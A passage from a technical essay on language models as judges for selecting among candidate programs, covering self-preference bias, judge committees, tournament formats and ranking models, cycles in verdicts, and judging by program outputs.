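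Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges. Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. All four judges favoured answers from their own model family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and by 6.7 on average. Adding human verdicts as a further check on quality did not shrink the effect.

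They also warn that self-preference may work differently for code and mathematics. According to Awuni and colleagues, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the apparent self-preference on tasks with checkable answers reflects better output.

Ansari and colleagues used the same principle with rankings. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising physicians and then ranked all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. No physicians had checked the answers, so a judge that disagreed with the others about its own answer could have been right. But the judges can't all have been right, because the figures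 imply that they gave their own answers an average place of about 3.4, and the places of eight answers must average 4.5.

### Why hiding the author's name does little

The one test on code found no sign that judges favour their own work because they see who wrote it, which is the bias that removing names would fix. *The Quiet Bundling*, an essay in the Free Systems newsletter, reports that the coding agents Claude and Codex both graded 25 Python snippets of varying quality, which the experimenters had labelled at random as the work of Claude, Codex, a human programmer or no stated author. Neither agent gave meaningfully higher grades to code labelled as its own company's. Because the labels were random, the experiment tested only the effect of the name, not the effect of the code's style.

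The medical study tested names and style together. It found the 1.22-place bias with the names hidden. When Ansari and colleagues revealed them for 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding names from a code judge is still sensible, since *Bias in the Loop* found that small judges can respond to notes about a program's origin, but doing so does not make the judge impartial.

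The most likely explanation is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it reads, and it assigns higher probabilities to text that resembles its own output. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, judges assigned about twice the probability to a typical token in an answer from their own model family as to one from another family. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. This does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, because predictable text may also be clearer or better.

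Changing the style gives more direct evidence. Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" style. The DBG score fell from 3.3 to 1.4 points for Llama-3.1-70B and from 18.7 to 7.2 for the 8B version. These were chat answers, but surface form also affects verdicts on code. Crupi and colleagues took working functions that GPT-4 had approved and rewrote them without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming a variable or replacing one kind of loop with another. GPT-4 rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Some of these reversals may be due to inconsistency alone, since the researchers did not ask GPT-4 to judge the unchanged functions again.

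A tournament could apply the same idea by automatically formatting every candidate and renaming its variables before judging. None of these studies tested whether that reduces self-preference on code. Rewriting with a language model would be riskier, because the rewrite could introduce a bug or fix one.

### What a committee adds

The case for a committee rests on the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which says that adding voters makes a majority vote more accurate if the voters are right more often than not and err independently. If three such judges are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

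Now suppose that the three judges share one verdict in half of all cases, which is right 80% of the time, and vote independently in the rest. The majority is then right in 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 89.6% = 84.8% of cases. If they always share a verdict, the figure is 80%, and the other two judges add only cost. When half the verdicts are shared, the figure stays below 90% however many judges are added.

When judges differ in accuracy, a committee can be less accurate than its best member. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right only 79.2% of the time, even if their errors are independent, because the two weaker judges can outvote the strong one.

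Researchers measure the overlap by checking how often two judges are wrong on the same items. From the average correlation ρ between judges' errors, a standard formula estimates how many independent votes a committee of n judges is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In the half-shared example, ρ is 0.5, so three judges are worth 1.5 votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, a committee of any size would be worth less than 2.6 votes. On a pairwise preference task, the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes.

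The committee was 72.0% accurate on the main sentence task, and its best member was 71.8% accurate. On two related datasets, the best single judge beat the committee by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on almost every such item. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

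Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree and treated the majority label from 100 annotators as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. A program's test results are less open to interpretation. However, other tasks give similar figures. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges gave 3.5 effective votes on preferences between model answers, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks product labels in online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt gave about 2.6 effective votes.

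That committee still beat each of its members, so a committee can help even when its members' errors overlap. Designers also seldom know in advance which judge is best, and a committee limits the damage from choosing a poor one. *SynthAVE* supports mixing model families, since it found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families. At those rates, three judges from the same family are worth only about 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families about 1.8. Asking one model in three different ways therefore adds less than asking three different models.

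Mixing families also reduces self-preference if the mix is balanced. When each family that wrote candidates has one judge, every candidate has one judge inclined to favour it, and much of the favouritism cancels out. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced committee with one in which a judge shared a family with only one of the two candidates, and 18.5% of the outcomes changed. Balancing the committee can't cancel a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for the way language models write over the way people do.

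### Committees that must agree on SQL

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested committees on queries written in SQL, a database language. They had 15 open models answer 82 plain-English requests about an online shop's database. A query counted as correct only if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten separate databases. The six most accurate models then judged all 492 of their own and each other's queries, in every possible committee of one to six members. A committee approved a query only if all its members did.

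Ullah and Serwadda scored each committee by subtracting the share of wrong queries it approved from the share of correct ones it approved. A perfect committee would score 1, and one that approved everything would score 0. The best single judges scored just under 0.4. Some judges approved nearly every correct query but also approved more than 60% of the wrong ones. Pairs and trios did slightly better, and the best of them approved nearly all the correct queries and somewhat less than 60% of the wrong ones.

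If the judges' errors were independent and each judge accepted 60% of wrong queries, requiring two to agree would reduce that to 36%, and requiring three would reduce it to 22%. These rates are approximate, but the actual improvement was much smaller, which suggests that the judges missed many of the same faults. This fits the findings on other tasks.

Committees of four or five judges approved few wrong queries, but they also rejected more correct ones than smaller committees did, because each added judge could veto a query. Committees that included the two strongest models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were often among the best of their size.

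The effect of letting a model judge its own queries depended on the model. The gpt-oss models judged their own queries well, while CodeLlama 34B could not tell its correct queries from its wrong ones and scored about 0. The good results are less certain than they look because five of the six models answered almost every request correctly, so the rate at which judges approved their wrong queries was measured on only a handful of cases. All the queries also concerned a single shop database.

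Ullah and Serwadda recommend small committees that approve only unanimously when approving a wrong query is worse than sending a correct one to a person for review. A tournament has no such reviewer, so a program that the committee rejects may be lost permanently. If five judges each approve 90% of correct programs and err independently, all five approve a given correct program only 59% of the time. With three correct programs in the pool, this committee would reject all of them about 7% of the time. With only one, it would reject that program 41% of the time. Judges that make the same mistakes also tend to approve the same correct programs, so a committee of them rejects fewer correct programs but also catches fewer wrong ones.

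## How are many pairwise verdicts turned into one winner?

Tournament designers must choose which pairs of programs the judge compares and how to turn the verdicts into a ranking. In the experiments that varied the number of comparisons, the gains levelled off at between four and ten comparisons per candidate.

### Four ways to schedule the comparisons

In a *knockout*, the loser of each match leaves the tournament and the winner meets another winner. In a *round robin*, the judge compares every candidate with every other. The *Swiss system*, borrowed from chess, runs a fixed number of rounds, pairs candidates with similar records and eliminates nobody. With *random pairings*, each candidate meets a few opponents chosen at random, and a statistical model adjusts for the opponents' strength. The table compares the four formats for 16 candidates, with five rounds of the Swiss system and four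 random opponents per candidate.

| Format | Comparisons | Steps that must run in sequence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 15 | 4 | One wrong verdict can remove the best program |
| Round robin | 120 | 1 | The cost grows with the square of the pool |
| Swiss system | 40 | 5 | Early errors affect later pairings |
| Random pairings and a fitted model | 32 | 1 | Each candidate's score depends on very few verdicts |

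Suppose that only one of the 16 programs is correct and that the judge picks it over a wrong one 80% of the time. In a knockout, it has to win four matches in a row, which has a 41% chance (0.8⁴). In a round robin, it wins 12 of its 15 matches on average, while a wrong program wins about 7 if the judge chooses between wrong programs at random. The correct program can therefore lose several matches and still finish first.

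A knockout can also go wrong when two strong candidates meet early. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by first asking the judge for a rough ranking of all the candidates and using it to keep the likely best ones apart. After each round, another model adds finer questions to the judge's checklist. With eight candidates, SEAL takes about 11.9 calls per task, compared with 28 for a round robin. When both methods ranked eight models by their HumanEval programs, the rankings had a correlation of 0.95 and put the same model first.

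The extra steps added little on code. The same seeded bracket without the changing checklist reached a correlation of 0.93, and scoring each program separately reached 0.95, with each method taking 8 calls. The study doesn't show that a seeded knockout finds the best program for a single task. Its rankings combine results from about 160 tasks, which averages out many errors, and it compares them with the judge's own round robin, not with test results.

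### The knockout theorem

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute*, proved that a knockout can be made as reliable as the user wants under two assumptions. The first is that the model has some chance p_gen, greater than zero, of writing a correct candidate. The second is that in every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect candidate, a single comparison picks the correct one with a probability of at least p_comp, which must be greater than 0.5. Both the candidates and the repeated comparisons must be independent draws. With N candidates and K comparisons per match, decided by majority,

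P(failure) ≤ (1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × e^(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²)

The first term is the probability that the pool contains no correct candidate. The second adds up the chances of failure along a correct candidate's path through the bracket, which is at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ matches long. The exponential is an upper limit on the chance that the majority gets a given match wrong. If the candidate loses to another correct one, the path continues with the winner.

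Suppose there are 16 candidates, each with a 0.2 chance of being correct, and a judge that is right 70% of the time makes 50 comparisons per match. The first term is 0.8¹⁶, or 2.8%, and the second is 4 × e⁻⁴, or 7.3%. The theorem therefore guarantees a failure rate of at most 10.1%. The whole process takes 16 calls to write the programs and 750 to compare them.

If the judge's errors are independent, a majority of 50 votes is wrong only about 0.2% of the time, and the tournament fails about 3% of the time, less often than the guarantee allows. Nearly all of these failures occur because the pool contains no correct program. With a single comparison per match, the same tournament returns a correct program only 53% of the time.

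Chen, Pan and colleagues also proved that enlarging the pool is enough, even with one comparison per match. If a fraction p of the candidates in one round is correct, the fraction in the next round is at least

p² + 2p(1 − p) × p_comp

because a correct candidate advances whenever both are correct, and with probability p_comp when only one is. Starting from 0.2 with a 70% judge, the fraction rises to 0.26, 0.34, 0.43 and 0.53 over four rounds. It passes 0.9 after nine rounds, which requires 512 candidates and 1,023 calls in all. In this example, repeating the comparisons is the cheaper way to gain reliability.

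All of this depends on the second assumption, which a judge's average accuracy can't establish. A judge that scores 70% on a benchmark may be right 70% of the time on every pair, or it may be right every time on 70% of pairs and wrong every time on the rest. In the second case, 50 votes give the same result as one, and if the misjudged pairs are scattered at random, the tournament succeeds 53% of the time instead of 97%.

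Repeating a comparison can even lower the correct program's chance of advancing. If the judge picks the correct program in a particular pair only 40% of the time, that program has a 40% chance of advancing on a single comparison, but only about an 8% chance on a majority vote over 50 comparisons.

Real judges make both kinds of error. With unlimited votes, Qwen3-4B would reach the 76% accuracy estimated earlier. If its remaining errors were scattered at random, the 16-candidate knockout would then return a correct program about 64% of the time.

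The best way to use a limited number of calls depends on whether the judge's errors are independent or fixed. In the earlier example with one correct program and an 80% judge, 120 calls allow eight comparisons in each knockout match. The correct program then wins the tournament 87% of the time if the errors are independent, but the figure stays at 41% if they are fixed. A round robin spreads the 120 calls over all the pairs, so the correct program loses only one match to each fixed misjudgement.

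Chen, Pan and colleagues based their second method, a league, on this idea. The judge compares each candidate with K opponents, and the candidate with the highest average win rate is selected. The league can still work if the judge gets particular pairs wrong every time, as long as some correct candidates have a higher average win rate than every incorrect one. They proved that the league's failure rate also falls towards zero, but their bound on that rate is useless for small pools because, with 16 candidates, it exceeds 1 however large the gap in win rates is.

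Their experiments used multiple-choice and mathematics questions, not code. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of a mixture of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 rose from 45% with one candidate to 55% with a knockout among 64. Accuracy did not approach 100% because many questions violate the assumptions. In fresh runs, accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points on questions where, in earlier runs, the judge had seemed better than chance and the pool had contained both right and wrong answers. The league performed about as well as the knockout when given the same candidates. With 16 candidates, the league's accuracy stopped rising once each candidate had met about four or five opponents.

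### Win rates and fitted strengths

When candidates meet different opponents, their win rates aren't directly comparable. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each candidate i a positive strength π_i such that

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

If one program has strength 15 and another has strength 5, the first should win 75% of their comparisons. Many papers write the same model with scores s_i = ln π_i, so the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. To fit the model, the system looks for the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable, which means maximising the sum of ln[π_winner / (π_winner + π_loser)] over all comparisons.

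In this invented record of 14 comparisons among four programs, the win rate and the fitted strength disagree about the winner.

| Program | Record | Win rate | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3–2 against B | 60% | 15 |
| B | 2–3 against A, 2–1 against C | 50% | 10 |
| C | 1–2 against B, 5–1 against D | 67% | 5 |
| D | 1–5 against C | 17% | 1 |

C has the best win rate because six of its nine comparisons were against D, the weakest program. A was compared only with B, which had beaten C. The model ranks A first and predicts that A would beat C 75% of the time, although the two were never compared.

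*PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the measured performance of their programs, fits strengths with the MM algorithm. The algorithm starts with any positive strengths, then replaces each one with the candidate's number of wins divided by the sum, over its comparisons, of 1 / (own strength + opponent's strength). It repeats this step until the strengths barely change. For the strengths in the table, the step gives 3 / (5 × 1/25) = 15 for A and 6 / (3 × 1/15 + 6 × 1/6) = 5 for C, which are the values they already have.

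A ranks above C on little evidence. If one of B's two wins against C had gone the other way, C would be twice as strong as B and would rank above A. The strengths alone don't show how easily this order could change. They are also relative, since multiplying all four by the same number changes no prediction. A program can therefore have the highest strength in a pool where every program is wrong.

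Zhou and colleagues use the model because their judge makes only 40 of the 190 possible comparisons among 20 programs, with each program appearing in four. A tie counts as half a win for each side. They slightly penalize extreme scores because otherwise the fit would give an unbeaten program infinite strength. When they applied this ranking to the original pools, the top program was correct on 72% of problems, compared with 61% for a random choice.

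When every candidate meets every other equally often, as in a round robin, ranking candidates by Bradley–Terry strength gives the same order as ranking them by win rate. Counting wins is therefore enough to choose the winner.

### Spending comparisons on close contests

Random pairing wastes some comparisons on candidates so unequal that the result is predictable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is one candidate's chance of winning. This product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 for a match with a 90% favourite, so the even match is almost three times as informative.

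The Swiss system finds closer matches without knowing the strengths in advance. *SABER-Math* (2026) uses a version of it to rank mathematical search results. The first round pairs candidates at random. In every later round, each candidate meets an opponent it hasn't faced whose number of wins is as close as possible to its own. A Bradley–Terry fit then produces the final scores, because raw win rates would be misleading when strong candidates mostly play each other and so lose more often.

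*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) handles the problem with a simpler rule from chess. It runs up to five Swiss rounds among ten reward programs, which score how well a learning agent is doing. Ties go to the candidate whose opponents had the better records. Five rounds take at most 25 comparisons, against 45 for a round robin. The judge sees images of the trained agents' behaviour instead of the code, so the result gives little evidence of how well Swiss pairing works when a judge only reads programs.

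Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, tested Swiss-style ranking directly on code. The model that wrote the programs also judges them, rating both programs in a pair from 1 to 10. The gap between the ratings determines how much the verdict counts:

weight = max(|rating of i − rating of j| / 9, τ)

where τ is a small minimum. A 9–3 verdict, for example, has six times the weight of a 6–5 verdict. Each candidate's score is its weighted win rate. The system first makes sure that every candidate has a minimum number of comparisons, then spends the rest of its budget on neighbours in the ranking, giving priority to pairs that haven't met. The weighting helps only if the judge is more often right when its ratings are further apart. A confident mistake counts for more than a hesitant one.

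Given 16 candidates per problem, a model chose better programs with V1 than by rating each program separately. On CodeContests, a set of 165 competition problems, V1 raised accuracy from 66.1% to 73.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4% to 46.1% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. V1 also did better when both methods had the same total number of calls for writing and judging. With 64 calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on the code benchmarks with V1 and 33% with separate ratings.

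Two cases show why. On one problem, the separate ratings gave 12 of the 16 programs full marks, and the system chose one that would exceed the time limit. When the judge compared programs side by side, it preferred one with a faster algorithm. On another problem, only one of the 16 programs was correct. Rated separately, the correct program received 8 out of 10, behind a wrong program with 10, but it won its pairwise comparisons and came first.

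The evidence for the Swiss schedule itself is weaker. With 48 comparisons on the 131 problems of a LiveCodeBench release, V1 reached 76.3% and random pairing 72.5%. The difference is five problems, too few to show a reliable advantage. V1's gain over separate ratings is larger and appears across several sets of problems, so pairwise judging probably accounts for more of its improvement than the choice of opponents does.

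V1 also helped select patches for real software. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Lite, then chose among them after seeing only the issue and the proposed changes. Pairwise ranking resolved 33.3% of the issues, compared with 28.3% for rating each patch separately and 26.3% for taking the first patch.

### Double Thompson Sampling

A Swiss tournament pairs closely matched programs throughout the ranking, but the order of the twelfth and thirteenth programs matters little when a system needs only one winner. *Dueling bandit* algorithms, which choose each comparison based on the verdicts so far, can concentrate on the top candidates. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) introduced one that tests candidates in proportion to how plausible it is that they are the best.

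The algorithm records the wins and losses for each pair. If i has beaten j a times and lost b times, it models the chance that i beats j with the distribution Beta(a + 1, b + 1), which is wide after a few comparisons and narrow after many. To choose a pair, it first uses an optimistic estimate to count how many opponents each candidate might beat, and keeps only the candidates with the highest count. It then draws a random value from each pair's distribution and selects the remaining candidate that beats the most others in that draw. For the opponent, it makes a fresh draw and selects the candidate with the highest drawn chance of beating the first, excluding any that are already clearly better than the first based on the record. After the comparison, it updates the record and chooses another pair.

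The random draws let the algorithm keep comparing candidates whose quality is still uncertain. A candidate with one win and one loss against a rival comes out ahead in half of the draws. One with two wins and eight losses does so in only about 3%, so the algorithm seldom picks it for more comparisons.

Wu and Liu look for the *Copeland winner*, the candidate that beats the largest number of others more than half the time. There is always at least one Copeland winner, and sometimes several, but there may be no candidate that beats all the others. *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (2022) notes that the theoretical limit on wasted comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates, so the method is most practical for small pools.

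The theory also assumes that presentation order doesn't affect the verdict and that each repeated comparison is a new observation. Position bias violates the first assumption. A judge at temperature zero violates the second, because the algorithm would count each identical verdict as new evidence.

*Duel-Evolve* adapts the method to a pool that grows as models write new programs. It fits one Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons, instead of keeping a separate record for each pair, and gives every candidate an estimated score with a margin of uncertainty. It then draws a random score for each candidate from these estimates and pairs the candidates with the highest draws. Suppose the leader has a score of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A new candidate with a score of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8 would draw a higher score than the leader about one time in six, while an old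 candidate with the same score but a standard deviation of 0.2 would do so about one time in 400.

A candidate drops out of further comparisons when the top of its range lies below the bottom of the best candidate's range. Its past verdicts stay in the fit because they help estimate its opponents' strength. Duel-Evolve draws a batch of pairs at once, which lets the judge compare them in parallel. Wu and Liu's original version waits for each verdict before choosing the next pair.

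### A tournament for olympiad problems

The International Olympiad in Informatics is a yearly programming contest for school students. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (October 2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues reported the first gold-level score by a model whose weights anyone can download. Their system, GenCluster, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and scored 446.75 out of 600 on the 2025 problems, above the best silver medallist's 436.72.

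The six problems consist of 39 subtasks, and the model wrote 5,000 candidates for each. A tournament among that many programs would have taken a great deal of computation, so Samadi and colleagues first grouped those that behaved alike. The model wrote programs that generate test inputs and others that check whether an input is valid. The system ran every candidate on 100 inputs that at least 75% of the checkers accepted, and put candidates with identical outputs in the same cluster. It had no correct answers for these inputs, so it could tell that two programs differed but not which was right.

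The candidate with the longest reasoning in each cluster then represented it in ten matches against randomly chosen clusters, with the order of presentation balanced. The system ranked the clusters by number of wins and submitted programs from the top clusters in turn, up to the contest's limit of 50 per problem. The table shows the score for different ways of ordering the submissions.

| Ordering | Score out of 600 |
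|---|---|
| Random | 300.10 |
| Longest reasoning first | 277.36 |
| Largest cluster first | 299.87 |
| Clusters with the most common outputs first | 314.22 |
| Tournament with random representatives | 406.49 |
| Tournament ranked by the judge's average rating | 441.11 |
| Tournament ranked by wins | 446.75 |

Clustering without a tournament was hardly better than submitting candidates at random. On hard problems, most candidates are wrong, so those in the largest cluster often share the same mistake. Adding the judge raised the score by more than 130 points over the best ordering without one. Counting wins and averaging ratings differed by less than 6 points in a single run with 5,000 candidates, which is weak evidence for either method.

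One match per cluster was clearly too few, and the gains had mostly levelled off at ten. Random error remained, since an average candidate's win rate still has a standard error of about 16 percentage points after ten matches. Samadi and colleagues suggest that the limits of the judge may explain the plateau. A rough order may also have been good enough, because the system could submit 50 programs per problem and the contest's grader showed when a subtask was solved. The best available program was in one of the top 50 clusters for 35 of the 39 subtasks. A user who wants a single program needs a more accurate ranking.

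The tournament used about 7.3 billion tokens, as many as writing the candidates did.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Any of these methods can receive verdicts that contradict one another. A judge is *non-transitive* when it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A judge that chose at random between each pair would produce such a cycle in a quarter of groups of three, on average.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judges' verdicts form cycles on AlpacaEval, a set of general prompts that includes some coding. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on 4.0% of prompts when the three models that wrote the answers differed widely in quality, and on 8.5% when the models were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts formed cycles on 21 to 23% of prompts in all cases, close to the rate for coin tosses.

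Newer judges are not always more consistent. On long written answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

Even when few groups of three candidates form cycles, a pool can contain many cycles. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1% of the groups of three formed cycles, but 33 to 50% of the documents had at least one. Eight candidates make 56 groups of three and 20 make 1,140, so at a rate of 1%, a pool of 20 would contain about 11 cycles on average.

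Position bias causes many of the cycles in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu and colleagues found more cycles where GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts depended more heavily on the order in which it saw the candidates. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced its cycles by 17 to 44% compared with random ordering. Some cycles remained even where every verdict was the same in both orders. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles, and allowing ties increased both.

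*Voting with the Graph* (2025) distinguishes between cycles that come from random error and cycles that reflect several standards at once. A judge might prefer candidate A to B because A handles unusual inputs better, B to C because B is faster, and C to A because C follows the task description more closely. Each preference would be reasonable, but together they would not rank the three candidates.

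For code with a pass/fail test, the effect of a three-program cycle depends on whether the programs are correct. If some are correct and some are not, exactly one of the three verdicts prefers an incorrect program to a correct one. If all three are correct or all three are incorrect, the cycle doesn't affect whether the tournament finds a working program, as long as it picks one of the three. A cycle is therefore a reason to check those programs again, preferably by running them, but it doesn't show which verdict was mistaken.

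In a knockout, the draw can determine who wins. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. If A meets B in the first round, A wins and then loses the final to C. If A meets C first, the champion is B, and if B meets C first, the champion is A. The judge's verdicts are the same in all three brackets, but the cycle goes undetected because each bracket omits one of the three matches among A, B and C.

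A round robin shows the cycle as a three-way tie, with two wins each. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same record gives A, B and C equal strength, because a single scale can't represent a cycle. With random or Swiss pairings, the result depends on which matches took place. If A met B and B met C but A never met C, the ranking puts A first and doesn't show the cycle. Double Thompson Sampling can accept any of the three, since all are Copeland winners, and keeps running comparisons on them.

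Comparing every pair also makes a ranking less dependent on the choice of opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their results against one fixed opponent, then repeated this with each model as the opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking. After adjusting for answer length, rankings from a round robin with a Bradley–Terry fit had a 96.4% rank correlation with human preferences, compared with 95.0% for the standard method with one fixed opponent.

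More elaborate repairs have not consistently helped. Gupta and Kumar tested one that finds the ranking contradicted by the fewest verdicts, and compared the resulting rankings with human rankings of the summaries' coherence. Switching from simple win rates to this method raised agreement from 0.571 to 0.643 for Llama 3.1 70B, but lowered it from 0.714 to 0.643 for GPT-4o mini. The switch made no difference for the other two judges.

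## What changes when the programs are run?

When a system runs two programs on the same input, the judge can decide which output is right, which is usually easier than deciding which program is better. In one experiment, a judge that saw outputs solved about 2 percentage points more problems than a judge that only read the code. In another, an execution tool raised judges' accuracy by more than 30 points, but without the tool those judges had done worse than chance.

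In the largest-number example, the judge always chose the longer, faulty program when it only read the code. If the system runs both programs on the list −5, −2, the three-line program returns −2 and the longer one returns 0. The judge then only has to decide which output is the largest number in the list, and it does not need to see the code.

On the list 3, 7, 2, however, both programs return 7, so this test gives no reason to prefer one. The method needs a *distinguishing input*, one on which two candidates behave differently.

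### A tournament between outputs

*ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) selects among candidate programs by asking a language model two kinds of question. The first is which of two sets of outputs suits the task better. The second is whether two programs always behave alike and, if not, on which input they differ.

Suppose the task is to return the median of a list, which is the middle value of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle values if its length is even. The pool contains three Python programs.

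| Program | Code | Output for 9, 1, 5 | Output for 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `return sorted(x)[len(x)//2]` | 5 | 3 |
| B | `return statistics.median(x)` | 5 | 2.5 |
| C | `return x[len(x)//2]` | 1 | 3 |

The system runs the programs on the input 9, 1, 5 and groups them by output, so A and B form one cluster and C forms another. It then prompts the model to choose whether the input's median is 5 or 1. The model chooses 5, so the cluster with A and B wins. With more clusters, the system would compare every pair and keep the cluster with the most wins.

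Next, the system prompts the model to judge whether A and B always behave alike. The model's output is "no", with the list 1, 2, 3, 4 as a counterexample. The system runs both programs on that list to check. A returns 3 and B returns 2.5, so the system splits the cluster. It then prompts the model to choose the right output, the model selects 2.5, and only B remains. A majority vote on this second list would have chosen the wrong output, because A and C both return 3.

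If the model claims that two programs behave differently when they don't, running them exposes the error. Missing a real difference is more dangerous, because a wrong program can then stay in the winning cluster. On HumanEval, OpenAI's o1-mini chose the right outputs in 87% of comparisons for programs by CodeLlama and 96% for programs by DeepSeek-Coder. It was worse at finding inputs that distinguish a correct program from a wrong one, succeeding for 72% of the CodeLlama pairs and 61% of the DeepSeek-Coder pairs.

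Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the right cluster is likely to win if the model's answers are independent and better than chance. They argue that the answers are independent because the model has no memory between calls. But a model without memory can still make the same mistake in every call, as the experiments on repeated verdicts and committees showed, so the measured results are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

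For programs written by five older models, the system picked a correct one 13.0 percentage points more often on average than B4, a statistical method that relies on model-written tests. The gain ranged from 0 to 30 points. Part of the gain may come from the judge, o1-mini, which is much stronger than the models that wrote the programs. In a second experiment, a single model wrote ten programs per task, chose the first inputs and answered all the questions. Compared with taking each model's first program, this raised the success rate on LiveCodeBench from 66.7% to 95.8% for o1-mini and from 71.4% to 92.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 150 problems from APPS, another collection of programming tasks, DeepSeek-R1 gained only 8 points.

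These percentages look high because Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen leave out tasks where the candidates are all correct or all wrong. A perfect selector would score 100% on the remaining tasks. If they left out half of a benchmark's tasks, a 29-point gain on the rest would be about 15 points over the whole benchmark.

The system needs few questions because many programs behave alike. With 25 candidates from HumanEval, it used 25.7 questions on average, while comparing every pair would take 300. Removing the search for differences within the winning cluster lowered the success rate by 7.7 points. Choosing the largest cluster instead of asking the judge about outputs lowered it by 24.6 points, so the judge contributed far more than the grouping. Neither variant tests a judge that reads whole programs. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen say this task is too hard for language models, but they don't measure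 it.

### New inputs for every pair

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *S∗*. In their system, a model writes 16 programs and revises each one up to twice, using the results of the public tests, the few examples that come with a problem. The system then runs the programs on model-written inputs and clusters them by output. For each pair of clusters, it takes one program from each, asks the model for new inputs that would make their outputs differ, runs both programs on those inputs, and shows the model the results. The model picks the better program, and the system returns a random member of the cluster with the most wins.

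S∗ doesn't check for differences between programs within the winning cluster. If the first inputs in the median example were all lists of odd length, A and B would share a cluster, and S∗ could choose that cluster correctly and still return A half of the time.

On 511 LiveCodeBench problems, S∗ raised GPT-4o mini's score from 40.9% to 61.3% and o1-mini's from 76.5% to 85.3%. On CodeContests, it raised GPT-4o mini's score from 9.1% to 23.0%. These gains come from both revising programs and selecting among them. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, revising a single program raised the score from 44.8% to 51.5%, and choosing among 16 revised programs raised it to 64.6%.

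Li and colleagues then used a separate set of LiveCodeBench problems to compare four ways of choosing among the programs that passed the public tests.

| Model that wrote the programs | Judge sees outputs | Judge reads the code | Model-written tests | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.5% | 42.3% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 58.3% | 55.5% | 57.8% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.3% | 56.3% | 55.2% | 54.1% |
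| QwQ-32B | 69.7% | 68.6% | 65.9% | 64.3% |
| Average | 57.5% | 55.7% | 55.3% | 53.8% |

Every model did better when it saw the programs' outputs than when it read the code, by 1.8 points on average. Li and colleagues ran the experiment once, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The public tests had also removed the programs with the most obvious faults before the judging began. Li and colleagues report an average of 53.1% for model-written tests and conclude that the tests did not help, but the rows in their table average 55.3%, 1.5 points better than a random choice.

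### Giving the judge a tool

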